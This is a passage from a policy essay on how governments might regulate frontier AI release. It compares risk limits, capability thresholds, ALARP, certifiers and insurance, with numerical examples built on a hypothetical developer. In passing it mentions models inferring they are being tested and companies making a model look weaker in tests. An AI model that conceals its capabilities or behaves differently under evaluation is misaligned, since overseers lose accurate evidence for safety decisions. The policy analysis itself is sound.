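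That prediction was too pessimistic. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that Anthropic's models were shut down for nineteen days and that the release of GPT-5.6 was restricted for two weeks. But according to TechCentral, Anthropic got its models back through a negotiation that the company itself said had no rules or protocol. The company had argued that less capable rival models could do the same things as Fable 5. A written rule could have settled in advance whether that comparison mattered. De Mooy proposes that the government publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep only its test methods secret, as export rules have done for encryption.

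Ball argues more persuasively that developers can learn which safeguards are good enough only by watching large numbers of people use them. If he is right, a developer that must prove safety before release can never gather the proof. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares AI with 1920s aviation, which took decades of regulation and technical progress to become safe. It also acknowledges that people who fear losing control of AI believe that danger is too great to learn about from mistakes.

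A limited release can provide some of the missing evidence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a duty to demonstrate safety could encourage developers to release models in phases. If the public would hold 10 billion conversations with Tarn's model each year, opening it to 1% of users for three months would produce 25 million. If monitoring found no seriously harmful replies, Tarn could put the rate of such replies below about 1 in 8 million, compared with 1 in 330,000 after its tests. There would also be fewer signs from which the model could infer that it was being tested. But a terrorist group might not be among the first users, so Tarn would still learn little about how often such groups try or succeed.

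Companies that cannot meet a limit are also tempted to invent a better number. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company can exploit uncertain estimates to get the result it wants and make that result look plausible. Tarn could bring the top of its range down to the limit by assuming that terrorists make a serious attempt once a century instead of once a decade, and nobody has enough data to prove that assumption wrong.

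Legislators can require proof of safety without setting a number, but the result may be even stricter than a numerical target. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a California bill, proposed that year, that asked developers for a "positive safety determination" ruling out hazardous capabilities. Tarn would probably fail this test if its model gave novices any real help, however unlikely an attack was. Refusing permission makes most sense when the possible harm is irreversible and researchers can gather better evidence without a release. It makes less sense for ordinary cybercrime, where a limited release could reveal most of what the regulator needs to know.

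### Accept reasonable steps

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles while regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers apply them. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practice more easily than they can write a detailed rule. Tarn's regulator, for example, could ask why the testers had only a month, without having decided beforehand how long such tests should last. Schuett and colleagues want close supervision because they assume that companies' incentives conflict with the public interest.

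Anthropic once favoured an even lighter rule. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains that the company supported transparency laws because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and detailed legislation might have created pointless work and missed the most important risks. He argues that the dangers are now clear enough for the government to block releases.

The objection to accepting reasonable steps is that the public then carries an unstated risk. If Tarn may release its model because it took the expected precautions, the annual risk could be 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10,000, and no official has decided whether either is tolerable. Tarn can also look at its own estimate and then declare it acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think a number fixed in advance would make this motivated reasoning harder.

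A stated numerical limit would at least tell the public what the regulator is aiming for, though a defender of the duty could rightly answer that it wouldn't reduce the risk or make it any better known. Without a stated limit, nobody can tell whether a regulator that approves Tarn's release thinks the risk is small or just can't think of another precaution.

### Designs that combine the two

The mildest combination is a goal that binds only the regulator, as in US nuclear licensing. Tarn's estimate would not decide its case. But if the goal were 1 in 100,000 and the estimates for ten similar models averaged 1 in 70,000, the regulator would have to tighten its rules or explain why they were still adequate. The statute would need to set a deadline for that response, since the regulator could otherwise ignore the goal.

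Koessler and colleagues would use the number to help set capability thresholds. They find that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm and paid little attention to how likely the harm is. In their method, analysts choose a tolerable level of risk, model how a capability leads to harm, and find the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high.

Suppose one group per decade seriously tries to build a weapon with Tarn's model, the work has ten steps, and a finished weapon has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 1,000 people. If the group completes each step with probability $c$ and the safeguards don't stop it, the annual risk is

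$$\frac{1}{10} \times c^{10} \times \frac{1}{10}.$$

The risk reaches about 1 in 100,000 when $c$ is 50%, so 50% becomes the threshold. At 45%, Tarn's model is below the threshold, with a risk of about 1 in 300,000. A safety margin of more than five percentage points would put the model over the threshold, and Tarn would then need stronger safeguards. If those safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, the risk would stay below the regulator's number until novices could complete about 79% of the steps.

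Large errors in the risk estimate change this threshold much less than they change the risk. If groups tried ten times as often, the threshold would fall from 50% to 40%. If the whole estimate were a thousand times too low, it would fall to 25%. Testers can measure the difference between 40% and 50%, but nobody can distinguish a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in a million. Some uncertainty remains, since Tarn's 45% passes a threshold of 50% but fails one of 40%. The calculation also assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. If it does, the threshold has to be lower.

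Koessler and colleagues want the calculation to inform the threshold without determining it. Under their proposal, a company with good reason to distrust the calculation could keep a threshold that the calculation suggests is too high. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but a company that wants to release a model will find such reasons more easily than a regulator would.

Another design places a duty of effort below a firm upper limit, as British regulators do with ALARP. The band in which the duty applies can be wide enough to contain an entire uncertain estimate. An upper limit of 1 in 10,000 and a lower boundary of 1 in 10 million, for example, would contain Tarn's whole range. The regulator could then require Tarn to take every precaution whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, without first settling where in that range the true risk lay. But it would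 have to accept an upper limit ten times looser than its original number. The design offers less help with extinction, because even the superforecasters' estimate of the risk is thousands of times higher than Russell's limit.

Exceeding the upper limit need not mean an automatic ban. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the company might instead have to notify its board or the regulator, which could have a veto, or run further tests that include outsiders. These steps would suit a case where only the top of a wide range exceeds the limit.

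A government could also require Tarn to publish its estimate without setting a pass mark. Tarn would have less reason to lower the figure, because the model's release would not depend on it. If a rival with a similar model published a figure a thousand times lower, outsiders could ask why. The regulator could also make developers forecast events common enough to check. If Tarn predicted two successful attacks on its safeguards in the coming year and researchers reported thirty, nobody should trust its estimates of rarer events.

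This design is weak because Tarn could publish a risk of 1 in 1,000 and release the model anyway. Anthropic's draft prospectus for a public share sale reportedly warns investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Common Dreams article objects that such a warning may protect the company from shareholder lawsuits but does nothing for everyone else who bears the risk.

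The remaining design tightens the limit as measurement improves. Koessler and colleagues would rely more on risk thresholds once estimates become more reliable, and Schuett and colleagues expect more specific rules to replace principles over time. A legislature could start with a duty of effort and later apply the limit to the top of each developer's range. If Tarn's analysts kept the same middle value but narrowed their range from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10, the top would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and Tarn would just meet the limit. This design would give developers a strong reason to pay for better evidence.

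If the law fixes a date for the change to a numerical limit and measurement has not improved by then, the regulator will have to choose between postponing the limit and effectively banning the models. It would be safer to wait until several independent teams can assess the same model and produce risk estimates within a factor of ten of each other. The teams could still agree because they share a mistake, but wide disagreement would show that the limit wasn't ready to use.

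### Who would judge the evidence

All these designs require someone to decide whether Tarn's evidence is good enough. Amodei proposes a federal system modelled on aviation regulation. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could accelerate the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release if the assessment showed "unacceptable risks". He also wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But he doesn't attach a probability to "unacceptable", so officials would have no rule for deciding whether Tarn's range is acceptable.

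OpenAI's rival proposal appeared eight days before Anthropic's and includes an evaluator that can't block deployment, as Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The institute adds that policymakers would still have to build much of what the proposal depends on. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the government halt dangerous deployments, while Anthropic's own draft bill would leave that decision to a federal judge, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

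In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on Finra, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI developers would fund it, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. TechCentral reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan.

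Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that comparable international bodies worked because countries or companies that broke their rules faced penalties. During the voluntary phase, Tarn could ignore an unfavourable result. A body funded by the companies could pay enough to attract experts, but it would also depend on the companies it judges. Neither Hassabis's body nor a federal agency could recall a model after its developer had published the weights, so any decision about an open model has to be made before publication.

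Ball opposes a single licensing body in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He argues that one agency could not cover so many different risks, would face political pressure and would hold too much power over a fundamental technology. He proposes that private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research inspect developers and check their claims about safeguards. If Tarn claimed that its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attacks, an inspector could test that claim without deciding how much risk the public should accept.

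Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an optional certificate based on such inspection. The government would authorise several private bodies, and each developer could choose one to certify that it met a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over harm caused by users' misuse of their models. The main danger in Tarn's estimate is an attack by a user, so a certificate would remove much of Tarn's liability for it. The exchange would be fair only if the certifier's standard were considerably stricter than a court's.

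Amodei offers a compulsory version, in which the government licenses private evaluators and inspects their work. Tarn might be able to choose its evaluator but could not do without one. In both versions, certifiers that compete for clients have a reason to be lenient. Ball's version includes safeguards against this. A government could reduce the temptation further by assigning evaluators to developers, or by repeating a sample of the evaluators' tests and revoking the licence of any that kept missing serious problems.

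An insurer would judge Tarn by setting a price for its cover. The writer Reddy describes how insurance improved safety in American nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act. Operators had to buy the maximum available private cover, and the insurers pooled the risk and sent their own engineers to inspect plants. Every operator would also have to contribute after a major accident at any plant, so each had a reason to watch the others. The government backed the system against losses too large for the pool.

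Tarn's insurer would face the same uncertain estimate as Tarn's regulator. The average annual loss on \$10 billion of cover would be \$1,000 at the bottom of the range and \$1 million at the top, before the insurer added expenses and profit. Reddy points out that nuclear insurers, by contrast, had fairly stable designs and earlier incidents to learn from. Victims of an AI-assisted attack might also struggle to prove that a model caused it. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has little more reason than Tarn to care about losses it could never pay.

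### Gaming, expertise and smaller companies

Each design invites a different kind of gaming, asks for different skills from whoever judges the evidence, and costs smaller companies a different amount.

| Design | How a company could game it | What the judge must be able to do | Cost to a smaller company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | Lower the estimate | Make an independent estimate | High, because each model needs a full risk estimate |
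| Goal that binds the regulator | Lobby for weak requirements | Estimate risk across the industry | Moderate, because the requirements are known in advance |
| Capability thresholds | Make the model look weaker in tests | Repeat the tests | Low if the model is weak |
| Upper limit with ALARP | Exaggerate what precautions cost | Check both costs and benefits | High near the limit, lower elsewhere |
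| Published estimates | Publish a range too wide to be wrong | Compare methods and check past forecasts | Moderate, because analysis is still necessary |
| Tightening limit | Keep estimates vague to delay the change | Recognise when estimates have become reliable | Low at first, then rising |
| Reasonable effort alone | Document precautions that achieve little | Know what the most careful companies do | Can be high if small companies owe the same precautions |

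One way to guard against a dishonest estimate is to prevent any one person from controlling all of it. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of a biological attack, such as acquiring the pathogen and releasing it. Someone who sees only one stage can't easily work out which answer would bring the total below the limit. A government could also make its own estimate, although that requires much more expertise than checking somebody else's.

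Neither companies nor governments can make a good estimate alone, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about terrorists and about weaknesses in society's defences. Ball doubts that the US government was ready to do its share in June 2026. He writes that nobody he knew in the administration had frontier AI experience, and that officials had fired the new head of the federal AI testing centre within days. Published thresholds would not solve this problem, because officials would still have to recognise when a company's argument that it had met them was weak.

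Producing an estimate takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A full assessment that costs \$20 million would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns \$20 billion and 20% at one that earns \$100 million. Hassabis would exempt start-ups. Amodei would cover only models above a computing threshold, but Ball warns that a fixed threshold will reach smaller firms as today's frontier models become ordinary. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore proposes applying the law to large developers instead of particular models.

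This would spare most start-ups, but a small company could still modify a powerful open model and remove its safeguards. To catch such cases, a regulator could run a basic capability test, at public expense, on any model that might be dangerous. Only developers whose models crossed the threshold would then have to pay for a full risk estimate.
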